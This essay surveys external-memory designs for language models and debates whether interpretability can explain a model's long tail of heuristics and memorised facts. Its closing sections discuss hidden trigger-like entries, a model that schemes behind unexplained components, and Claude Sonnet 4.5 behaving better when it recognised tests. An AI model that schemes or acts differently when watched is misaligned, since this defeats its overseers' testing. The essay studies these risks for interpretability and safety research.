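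Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, did the same at Meta with far larger memories. They replaced the MLP in a few layers with a long list of keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, all of which the model learns. An ordinary MLP layer may use thousands of its keys and values at once. A memory layer uses only the set $I$ of keys that best match the query $q$, a vector computed at the current position:

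$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{k_i \cdot q}}{\sum_{j \in I} e^{k_j \cdot q}}.$$

The output $y$ is an average of the matching values, weighted by how well their keys match $q$. Comparing $q$ with millions of keys would be slow, so each key consists of two halves. A layer with 1,024 first halves and 1,024 second halves has 1,048,576 possible keys, but it scores only 2,048 halves to find the best keys.

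Training uses the usual next-word prediction loss, so nothing forces facts into the memory. Still, the gains were largest on factual questions. A core of 1.3 billion parameters scored 32.6 on TriviaQA without a memory, 42.9 with a million values and 62.1 with 64 million. Llama 2 7B, which took ten times as much computation to train, scored 64.0.

However, with its largest memory, the small model had 139 billion parameters in total, about 20 times as many as Llama 2 7B. It needed less computation but far more storage, so the result doesn't show that facts compress better in a separate table.

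The gains on reasoning were smaller. With a core of 8 billion parameters and a memory of 64 billion, the TriviaQA score rose from 63.6 to 68.2. On HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts, it rose from 25.3 to 26.1. The score on one programming test rose by 1.8 points, and on another it fell by 2.

### Leaving the facts out of the loss

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, put the facts in a database outside the network. The key is a subject and a relation, and the stored item is the value as plain text. The team, from Cornell University, now calls this a limited-memory language model. The method has four steps:

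1. GPT-4o marks the facts in 1,000 documents and adds a database lookup for each one.
2. Smaller models learn from these examples, filter out bad lookups and annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produces a database of 54.6 million triples.
3. The new model trains on the annotated text, but the loss skips the values that the database returns.
4. When the finished model writes a lookup, a program searches the database for the closest key and inserts its value into the text. The model then continues writing.

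For the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769", the annotated text has a lookup for Napoleon's birth date, then the returned date, then the rest of the original sentence. If $R$ is the set of positions that hold returned values, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin R} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The model still has to predict the lookup and the date in the original sentence. The lookup result comes before that date, so the model can copy the date from it. Training therefore rewards writing the right lookup and copying the result, and does little to make the model memorise the date.

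The database would take up much of a small model's capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates that a founding year takes about nine bits, even for a model that can rule out implausible centuries. At nine bits each, 54.6 million values would take about 490 million bits. A model with 382 million parameters could hold about 760 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, but reaching that rate takes far more repetition than this model's eight passes through its data.

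The table below shows how models did on two tests. FactScore measures the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx tests whether the model can complete factual statements, and the scores here count an answer as correct if it appears among the first five predicted words.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| 382 million parameters, ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 |
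| 382 million parameters, with database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| The same model with the database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 |

The small model came close to one 18 times its size. But Zhao and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't quite fair, because their models were trained only on Wikipedia, while Llama 2 was trained on broader text. On a stricter T-REx measure, which counts only the first predicted token, the database made almost no difference (34.6 compared with 34.5), and Llama 2 7B scored 44.4.

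With the database off, the model wrote biographies about as badly as the ordinary model, which had learned few of these facts. On T-REx it did much worse than the ordinary model, so training did keep many facts out of its weights. It still completed 38.5% of the statements correctly. Some of these are probably guesses, since T-REx is part of LAMA, the dataset in which many facts could be guessed from names or common answers. Others may be facts that the annotation missed, and the researchers accept that some knowledge "remains unremoved".

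Deleting database entries also removed facts. On a benchmark about invented authors, this made the model statistically indistinguishable from one that had never learned those facts, without harming its other abilities.

The separation didn't damage general language ability, since models with and without a database did equally well on five language-understanding tests. The researchers didn't test reasoning that combines several facts, which they describe as outside the method's current scope. A successor, *Co-LMLM* (2026), replaces the triples with an index with no fixed format, and trains the model to search the index while it learns to predict text.

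### Blocks of weights for each topic

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) used a document's topic as the key in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by similarity, then divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and so on for four levels. A group can have its own block of extra neurons. When the model receives a question, a program finds the closest group at each level, fetches their blocks and adds the neurons to the core's MLP layers.

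The smallest model used the first three levels, with blocks that added 256, 64 and 16 neurons to each MLP layer. A question therefore fetches 336 neurons per layer, while the whole bank contains

$$16 \times 256 + 256 \times 64 + 4{,}096 \times 16 = 86{,}016$$

neurons per layer, or 256 times as many. In parameters, the model fetches 18 million out of 4.6 billion.

Training again uses the ordinary loss. Facts end up in the bank because each block trains only on documents from its own group. A block at the third level trains on about one document in 4,096, all on similar topics, so unrelated text can't overwrite a rare fact there. The core trains on every document and mostly learns what they have in common.

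The researchers divided 13 benchmarks into those that need specific knowledge, such as trivia questions, and those that need common knowledge, such as working out what a pronoun refers to:

| Model | Specific knowledge | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Core of 160 million parameters | 34.1% | 45.9% |
| Core with a general-purpose block | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| Core with fetched blocks | 40.3% | 48.7% |
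| Ordinary model of 410 million parameters | 40.9% | 52.3% |

The general-purpose block was the same size as the fetched blocks but was the same for every question. Choosing blocks by topic therefore added 4.6 points on specific knowledge but only 0.8 on common knowledge. The core with fetched blocks nearly matched the larger model on specific knowledge but scored 3.6 points lower on common knowledge. The core in the second and third rows trained on twice as much text as the other two models.

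The blocks helped most with rare facts. A core of 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct atomic numbers for 17% of the least mentioned chemical elements without its fetched blocks and 83% with them. In the 410-million-parameter model, blocking access to the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. Much of this knowledge was therefore in a part of the bank that the researchers could identify in advance, which isn't possible in an ordinary model.

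Moving facts out may also have improved the core. With only the general-purpose block, the 410-million-parameter core scored 55.5% on common knowledge, compared with 53.2% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. The extra block made the model about 12% larger, but judging by the difference between the ordinary 410-million and 1.4-billion models, the added size would explain only about 0.8 of the 2.3 points.

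### A table of short phrases

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at DeepSeek and Peking University built a memory called Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Its keys at each position are the last two tokens and the last three tokens. A hash function converts each key into row numbers in eight tables, so two keys that share a row in one table rarely share rows in all eight. The rows contain learned vectors, which the model joins into one vector $e_t$.

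The same phrase can mean different things in different contexts, so a gate controls how much of the result to use:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat{h}_t \cdot \hat{k}_t}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad k_t = W_K e_t.$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's current vector, which has $d$ entries. The hats mean that both vectors are scaled to a standard size, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model multiplies $W_V e_t$ by $\alpha_t$, mixes in results from a few earlier positions and adds the total to the residual stream. The gate opened strongly after phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "Princess of Wales". As with memory layers, the model learns everything through the ordinary loss.

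Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models trained on the same data, each with 26.7 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active per token. In one, an Engram table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 experts the model chooses from.

| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, recall | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA, recall, including obscure subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 |
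| MMLU, exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a supplied text | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| MATH, competition problems | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The gains were larger on reasoning than on recall. Cheng and his co-authors think this is because the table does some of the early layers' work. In an earlier study of an ordinary model, the vector at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" described the country of Wales after two layers, and described Diana only after six. At the last token of names, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without Engram. This suggests that the Engram model can use its later layers more for other processing.

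The table therefore seems to take over the task of combining the parts of a name, which early layers do in Pythia and which Google DeepMind's team tried to interpret. A phrase table can do this without storing every fact about the person. Since its keys are strings of words, it could also tie a fact to one wording. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table* (2026) tests how much of a model such a table can replace, and it checks some facts in two phrasings, such as "The capital of France is" and "The main city of France is".

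When the researchers switched off the table in the finished model, it kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading-comprehension tests. It kept 29% on TriviaQA, where its score fell from 50.7 to about 15. The model without a table had scored 48.8 on that test, so the table mainly moved knowledge rather than adding it.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the main store of facts. But the rest of the model may also have relied on the table to recognise names, so switching it off could stop the model from finding facts that are still in its own weights. Cheng and colleagues report only these two types of test because, as they note, switching off the table creates a mismatch with training. The retraining test used for unlearning could help separate the two explanations.

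Other groups quickly adopted the design. *NGM* (2026) reports that a Qwen model also uses a gated phrase table. *Lngram* (2026) builds its keys from the model's internal vectors instead of words, and its gains came mainly on tests of knowledge and common sense. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) trains the memory as a separate network and also found the largest gains on knowledge-heavy tasks.

### What the designs imply about ordinary models

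All four designs matched or came close to a larger or equally large ordinary model on recall:

| Design | Core | Memory | Ordinary model | Recall test | With memory | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory layers | 1.3 billion | 137 billion | 7 billion | TriviaQA | 62.1 | 64.0 |
| Limited-memory model | 382 million | 54.6 million triples | 7 billion | FactScore | 31.9 | 34.0 |
| Hierarchical memories | 160 million | 4.6 billion | 410 million | Average of seven tests | 40.3 | 40.9 |
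| Engram | 21.0 billion | 5.7 billion | 26.7 billion | TriviaQA | 50.7 | 48.8 |

A network can therefore use facts stored in a separate place. This doesn't mean that ordinary models store their facts separately, because the separation in these models comes from features that ordinary models lack, such as a loss that skips the values or blocks that train on only one topic.

The tables also don't show how many parameters the facts take up in an ordinary model. Apple's bank of 4.6 billion parameters made up for having 250 million fewer ordinary ones, but only on specific knowledge. Much of the bank probably covers topics outside the tests, and some of its content may be redundant. *FactorEngram* (2026) tries to reduce redundancy by building each table entry from a shared set of vectors, and reports benefits in models of about a billion parameters.

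Engram gives some indirect evidence about ordinary models. A model of 9.9 billion parameters predicted text best when the table held 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. Even with 60% of them in the table, which is about 5.3 billion parameters and more than half of the model, it predicted text about as well as one with experts and no table.

The result shows that a large part of next-word prediction depends on short phrases that a simple lookup can handle. It doesn't show that half of the ordinary model was a phrase table, because a model with a large table could be better at predicting names and worse at predictions that need computation, and still have the same average loss.

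### What stays in the core

Zhao and colleagues deliberately left common knowledge in the weights. A model can look up the name of Napoleon's mother only if it knows that people have mothers and that a biography might name them. Such knowledge applies to millions of sentences, so moving it to a database would save little space and require constant lookups. Apple's results support this choice, since fetched blocks barely improved common knowledge.

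Memory also can't replace all of a model's computation. Berges and colleagues got the best results with about three memory layers, and performance fell when they replaced more of the MLP layers. In the Engram experiments, the model got worse once too much space went to the table instead of the experts.

Facts that a model needs partway through its reasoning are harder to move. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model with a database has to look up which state Dallas is in, write down the answer and then look up the capital of Texas. This works if the model can identify which lookups to make. If it is asked why a footbridge sways when people walk across it, it has to connect the question to resonance before it can look up the relevant facts. Knowledge that helps the model choose what to look up is therefore useful in the weights, even if a database also contains it.

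### The cognitive core

Some researchers want to go further and train a small model with as few facts as possible. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls this a "cognitive core". The post *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes his description of it as a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". The blogger Sean Goedecke imagines one small enough to run constantly on a phone, where it could summarise notifications and look up background with a search engine.

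The nearly flat trend in factual knowledge per parameter suggests that developers can fit a model's skills into fewer parameters much more easily than its facts, which makes a separate memory for facts attractive. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters performs about as well on difficult maths and programming tests as leading models, including Kimi K2.5, which is more than 300 times larger. The paper proposes that reasoning with checkable answers fits into a compact set of parameters, while broad knowledge needs a large model.

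*HRM-Text* (2026) similarly reports a compact model that does well on maths without the broad memorisation that comes from training on trillions of words. It suggests pairing such a model with a separate store of facts but does not build one.

Maths contests and programming puzzles are favourable cases for this approach, because the question usually contains everything specific to the problem and the background knowledge needed is a limited set of methods. Medicine and law depend much more on knowing many specific facts. Goedecke's main worry is that reasoning itself may need a lot of background knowledge, in which case a core without it would also reason poorly.

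*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) gives an experimental argument for keeping facts in the weights. Models had to compare invented entities, working out their attributes from many other comparisons. A small transformer that had learned the facts during very long training answered almost perfectly, while GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the facts as text, failed. This is weak evidence against a cognitive core today, because the small model had trained on exactly this task and current models can reason for much longer before they answer.

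Karpathy raised a different difficulty in a 2024 comment that the programmer Simon Willison reposted. Examples of good thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text, so a model trained on that text learns both. He expected models to grow before they could shrink, because large models would first have to rewrite the text into a better form. Zhao and colleagues' method already depends on a similar step, since GPT-4o had to mark the facts before a small model could learn to do without them.

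## Is the long tail of heuristics a long tail of memorised facts?

We can move many of a model's facts into a separate memory, but we still have to explain the core that remains. Some researchers expect this core to consist largely of narrow heuristics with no overall design, which would rule out a compact explanation. This worry would be much less serious if most of the apparent heuristics were memorised facts, because an explanation can simply list those.

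### The pessimistic view

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023) is a written dialogue about how much of a model people can hope to explain. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, were sceptical. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, was more hopeful, but he still said he expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complex ways.

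The examples they discussed fit this description. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Shlegeris guessed that a program doing exactly this would recover only 10% to 20% of what such heads contribute to a model's predictions, and Greenblatt said this roughly matched Redwood's experiments. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that discourages the model from repeating earlier words. This description of the head explained 77% of its effect, and a more specific version explained only 30% to 40%.

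A commenter on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an OpenAI researcher's essay on the goal of fully understanding neural networks, gave a reason to expect such results. The commenter argued that reality is very detailed, and AI systems inherit so much of that detail that no human can keep it all in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't help much, because to be sure of the answer you would also have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network overrides it.

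### The last two per cent

To test an explanation, researchers can replace part of a model with the explanation and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They usually report the result as a percentage, with 0% for a crude baseline, such as guessing each word by how common it is, and 100% for the intact model.

Greenblatt argued that a high percentage on this scale can mean very little. He estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce the model to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, though he said he should double-check the numbers. To use invented figures, if the baseline has a loss of 7.0, the older model 2.1 and the newer one 2.0, the older model covers 4.9 of the 5.0 points, or 98%. An explanation that covers 90% might then describe only abilities that much weaker models also have, and he expected these to pose little danger.

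Nanda called this a compelling point but disagreed about what it implied. He thought the important differences between the two models came from a few places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from small improvements everywhere. He cited a study of much smaller models in which the larger ones differed mainly by predicting more words almost perfectly. If this holds for GPT-4, researchers could concentrate on those words, though they would still have to explain the predictions.

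He also suspected that the test itself causes some of the loss. Replacing one component puts the rest of the network in states that rarely occur otherwise, so performance can drop even if the explanation is right. Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the replacement method when the explanation might be wrong. Greenblatt was open to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which could help settle the disagreement.

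Whether the 98% standard is realistic depends partly on what the last 2% contains. If it is mostly rare facts, researchers could replace the retrieval machinery with a program that uses the original MLP layers as a lookup table. The program could then match the full model on those words without anyone having read the table. If the last 2% consists of rules, this shortcut would leave the rules that matter most in the unexplained MLP layers.

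### Facts, rules or a mixture

A model could store the detail it learns about the world as facts, as rules or as a mixture. If it stores mostly facts, the tail is long because the world contains many unrelated things. If it stores mostly rules, the tail is long because the model has learned a separate method for each of many small situations, such as continuing a Latin sentence in the subjunctive or closing a bracket in a particular programming language.

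A researcher can distinguish a heuristic from a stored fact by collecting the inputs on which some part of the model matters and sorting them by whether the training data contained them. Switching off a heuristic should worsen the model's answers on both groups, while switching off a stored fact should worsen them only on the training inputs, because a stored fact doesn't help with new ones.

The neurons that supply "Lima" as the capital of Peru don't help with a country the model has never read about, but a part of the model that adds "s" to make plurals also works for a noun that someone coined last week.

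The test has some complications:

- A new input has to involve a new subject. A model can use a stored capital in a sentence it has never seen, so new wording doesn't make the capital a rule.
- Researchers need the training data, which they have for models such as Pythia and OLMo but not for most leading ones.
- A rule of thumb passes the test for most new cases, but its exceptions are memorised.
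- The same neuron can take part in storing facts and in applying rules, so researchers have to test what a group of neurons does together.

The boundary between heuristics and memorised facts is also a matter of degree. Suppose a rule takes 60 bits to state and each answer it supplies would take 10 bits to store. The rule saves almost 10,000 bits if it covers a thousand answers, but nothing if it covers six, and then a model might as well store the answers. A very narrow heuristic is therefore nearly the same as a short list of facts.

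### Arithmetic as a test case

Arithmetic follows exact rules, so a model could learn the general method, but it could also memorise the answers. A table of every addition with numbers and results up to 1,000 has about 500,000 entries of about ten bits each. At 2 bits per parameter, the table would fit into 2.5 million parameters, or about 0.03% of an 8-billion-parameter model.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models use neither robust algorithms nor memorisation to do arithmetic. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and got similar results for Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts had two numbers and one of the four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =", and they used only prompts the model answered correctly.

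To find the circuit, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. When they replaced the output of everything outside this circuit with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

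The researchers then found that, for each operation, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer correctly. They plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and found recognisable patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others are active when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

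Many small contributions add up to the right answer, as in Pythia's recall of facts. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results ending in 8, and a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The range leaves 31 candidates, and the last digit reduces them to 158, 168 and 178. Of these, only 158 leaves a remainder of 2.

Nikankin and co-authors tested this account by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where that type should apply, and by less on other prompts. They also used only a prompt's numbers and answer to pick out the neurons that should matter for it. Switching these off damaged the answer much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose patterns didn't apply.

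These neurons aren't stored facts. The neuron in layer 24 responds to the whole region of subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, which contains 25,916 subtractions of numbers up to 1,000. This argument relies on how broad the patterns are. A more direct test would use Pythia and compare sums that appear in its training data with sums that don't.

The heuristics don't amount to the method taught in school either. Written subtraction works for any pair of numbers, but the model gets some pairs wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where too few heuristics applied. These neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation. Pythia's arithmetic seems to have relied mostly on the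 heuristics from the earliest version the team examined, so they probably didn't replace an earlier table of memorised answers.

A collection of narrow rules would also explain why arithmetic got so much worse when Goodfire deleted the weight directions with the lowest average curvature. But Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of pattern themselves, so they could have missed others. All four models also read numbers of up to three digits as one token, and a model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to written arithmetic.

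### How many rules there are depends on how we count

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a tidier account. It reports that three medium-sized models represent each number as a point on a helix and add numbers with the "Clock" algorithm. Adding means moving further round a circle, as on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A circle with 10 positions tracks the last digit, and one with 100 positions tracks the last two. For 226 + 68, these give 4 and 94, and an estimate of the total near 300 then gives 294.

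The researchers suggest that models use circles because estimates of size alone are too imprecise. In preliminary results, GPT-J would have been considerably less accurate if it had added numbers along a straight line.

Nikankin and colleagues described several models, including GPT-J, as a bag of heuristics. GPT-J could fit both that description and the clock description, because a neuron that responds to a certain last digit looks like a narrow rule when you study it alone but could be part of one clock. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use circular features, but consider them only part of the mechanism. Their account also covers subtraction, multiplication and division. Either way, a long list of patterns in neurons doesn't prove that the model has equally many unrelated rules.

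Lucius Bushnaq, who commented on the 2023 dialogue, made a similar argument with a thought experiment about a model that draws animals. Its early layers turn a request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever those numbers describe. The later layers contain no list of animals and would draw a unicorn if someone set the fifty numbers correctly. But a sparse autoencoder trained on these layers would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe", so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model contains a long list of animals.

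A commenter who writes as nostalgebraist replied that a language model does an enormous number of different things, usually only one or a few at a time. It could have a compact method for each, as the drawing model does, but the methods for Latin grammar and for drawing giraffes would have little in common. On that view, there is a long tail of tasks, and even if each task had a short explanation, there would still be very many explanations to write.

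### The heuristics hypothesis and its critics

The LessWrong forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* extends the idea to neural networks in general. The author defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function learned from training data, and suggests that networks generalise by combining heuristics in new ways and that even search and planning could consist of heuristics. The author guesses that one pass through a model uses between a thousand and a million of them.

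The post lists three levels of success for interpretability. The weakest is to break down a single forward pass into heuristics, which doesn't show how the model would handle a different input. The next is to understand all the heuristics for one task, and the strongest is to know every heuristic in the model and how they combine.

This definition doesn't separate facts from rules, because the author counts any lookup as a heuristic and gives the location of the Eiffel Tower as an example. A model that contained only a table of facts would therefore also be a bag of heuristics. Even if the hypothesis were completely true, researchers still wouldn't know whether they need a million explanations or one explanation and a list of facts.

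The author also concedes that anyone can break down any computation into heuristics if the bag is large enough, which one critic saw as a serious flaw. The author had hoped to avoid this problem by adding the claim that people will be able to understand the breakdown, but the critic objected that this doesn't follow from the hypothesis. A gate-by-gate description of a computer is hard to understand, even though each gate is easy to understand. The critic suggested limits that would make the hypothesis testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others. The author preferred to do more experiments first.

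Another critic pointed to evidence that language models also follow general procedures. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common online, and a shift of 1 is the simplest. A model that relied on familiarity alone should do best on 13 and have no special advantage on 1. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it did unusually well on 13, but it also did better on small shifts than familiarity would predict. The author replied that a heuristic for moving one letter forward would also explain this, if the model could repeat it only a limited number of times.

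That reply seems plausible, but anyone who gives it grants most of what matters for reverse-engineering. A rule for moving one letter forward, applied repeatedly, concisely explains many answers, and it matters little what we call it.

The evidence is also biased toward simple heuristics. As the post notes, researchers find them more easily than complicated structures, so successful studies will tend to report them. The failure to interpret how Pythia looks up sports could reflect the same bias, since a method that looks for readable patterns will find rules and miss lookup tables.

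### Skills learned in order of use

Eric Michaud and his co-authors proposed a model of the whole tail in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), which Nanda had cited. They suggest that a network's knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and larger networks learn more quanta.

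This could explain why models improve smoothly with size although each piece is all or nothing. Suppose that each word in a text depends on one quantum, and that the share of words that depend on the $k$-th most used quantum is

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta still lacks the right one for a share of words roughly proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} p_k \propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

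If $\alpha$ is 0.1, halving that share takes about a thousand ($2^{10}$) times as many quanta. Nearly all the quanta would then contribute only the last small part of performance, which is the pessimistic view.

A quantum can be a fact or a rule, so we can't tell from the model which the tail mostly contains. But a rule is used whenever any case it covers comes up, while a fact is used only when its subject does. For example, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 can learn from 25,916 subtractions, each of which might appear only a few times online. If the order of learning depends on use, broad rules should therefore be learned earlier, and the far end of the tail should contain mostly rare facts, exceptions and very narrow rules.

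This is an argument about what to expect, not a measurement. Researchers could check it by collecting the words that a large model predicts almost perfectly and a smaller one doesn't, then sorting them. Words that complete a rare name or date would count towards facts, and words that follow from the preceding text by some rule would count towards heuristics.

### A table can contain more than facts

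A table can store behaviour in the same way as it stores facts, so calling the tail "data" does not make it safe to leave unread. An entry that links a certain phrase to approving a payment has the same form as one that links France to Paris. The payment entry would also count as memorised in the test on new inputs, because it has no effect on them.

Du and colleagues' addition model shows that such an entry can be hard to detect. The model memorised 6108 as the answer to one sum and still solved new sums correctly, so testing it on other sums wouldn't have revealed the special case. Reading a sample of the table wouldn't help much either. A billion parameters could hold 222 million nine-bit entries, so someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finding a particular one.

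Greenblatt raised a broader form of this concern. He worried about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. If researchers leave most components unexplained, those components could contain the scheming. He added, in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, that even a complete explanation might not rule it out, because the explanation would be a huge program whose parts could interact in ways nobody foresaw. He thought that even if the field did well, its evidence probably wouldn't lower his estimate of the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten.

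To treat the long tail as data, we have to show what the model does with a value after looking it up. If the retrieval machinery only copies values into answers, a bad entry can make the model state something false but can't otherwise change its behaviour. A transformer's design doesn't guarantee this, because later layers can also read the value and may use it for more than producing the answer.

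This question seems easier to answer when facts are in a separate memory. Zhao and colleagues built a plain-text database, so a program can search it for entries that don't look like facts. The core network would still need examining, since their model kept some knowledge in its weights.

### Full reverse-engineering and the pragmatic alternative

The prospects for fully explaining a model differ a great deal between the possible answers:

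| If the tail is | A full explanation would have to cover | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly facts | The retrieval machinery, with the facts left as a list | Showing that no unread entry changes the model's behaviour |
| Mostly rules | Each rule and how the rules interact | The number of rules |
| A mixture | The machinery and the rules, with the facts left as a list | Separating rules from facts that share the same weights |

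If a model contained a million heuristics and a researcher needed ten minutes for each, studying them all would take about 83 years at 2,000 hours a year. AI systems could do much of this work, and they already label neurons automatically on a small scale. Interactions between heuristics would be harder to study, because a million heuristics form about 500 billion pairs.

Gao thinks the ambitious goal is still worth pursuing. He argues that it is often hard to tell from behaviour alone why a model does something, for example whether it is scheming, and that knowledge of mechanisms is more likely to apply to future models. He compares studying mechanisms to using a debugger instead of printing a few values and guessing. He also sees progress since 2022, when a study of how GPT-2 small works out who received something in a sentence found a circuit of over two dozen attention heads. His team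 has since trained models with very few connections, in which about half a dozen attention channels and neurons explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity.

Gao admits that this comparison is harder to make because his team trained new models to be interpretable instead of explaining existing ones, though he guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models. He also says that every current method still scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. His results concern skills. Sparse connections could make the rules in a model much simpler, but they can't shorten a list of arbitrary facts. If the tail is mostly facts, his approach could succeed only by leaving them as a list. If it is mostly rules, we still need to know how many small circuits there are and whether they stay simple when they work together.

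Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved in the other direction. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised the change in Nanda's view as a shift from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the new approach. Researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and use complicated methods only when simpler ones fail.

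The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's internal vectors, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of the rest of the model. This result doesn't depend on whether the tail consists of facts or rules, which is an advantage of the pragmatic approach.

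Google DeepMind argues that near-complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers remove one component, others often compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models now also work over many steps and use tools, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what needs explaining.

Most of these obstacles would remain if the tail were entirely facts, since they concern how a model computes, not how much it stores. The autoencoder error may be an exception, because a model that stores millions of rare facts may need more features than its autoencoder has. Researchers could test this by measuring whether the error is larger on text about obscure subjects than on text that needs only common knowledge.

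The team calls ambitious work one bet among several and wants it judged by what it achieves on tasks, not by how closely it approximates a network. Gao objects that a method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. The unexamined part of the tail makes this risk worse for the pragmatic approach, because a method that succeeds on every test could still miss a special case that no test has triggered.
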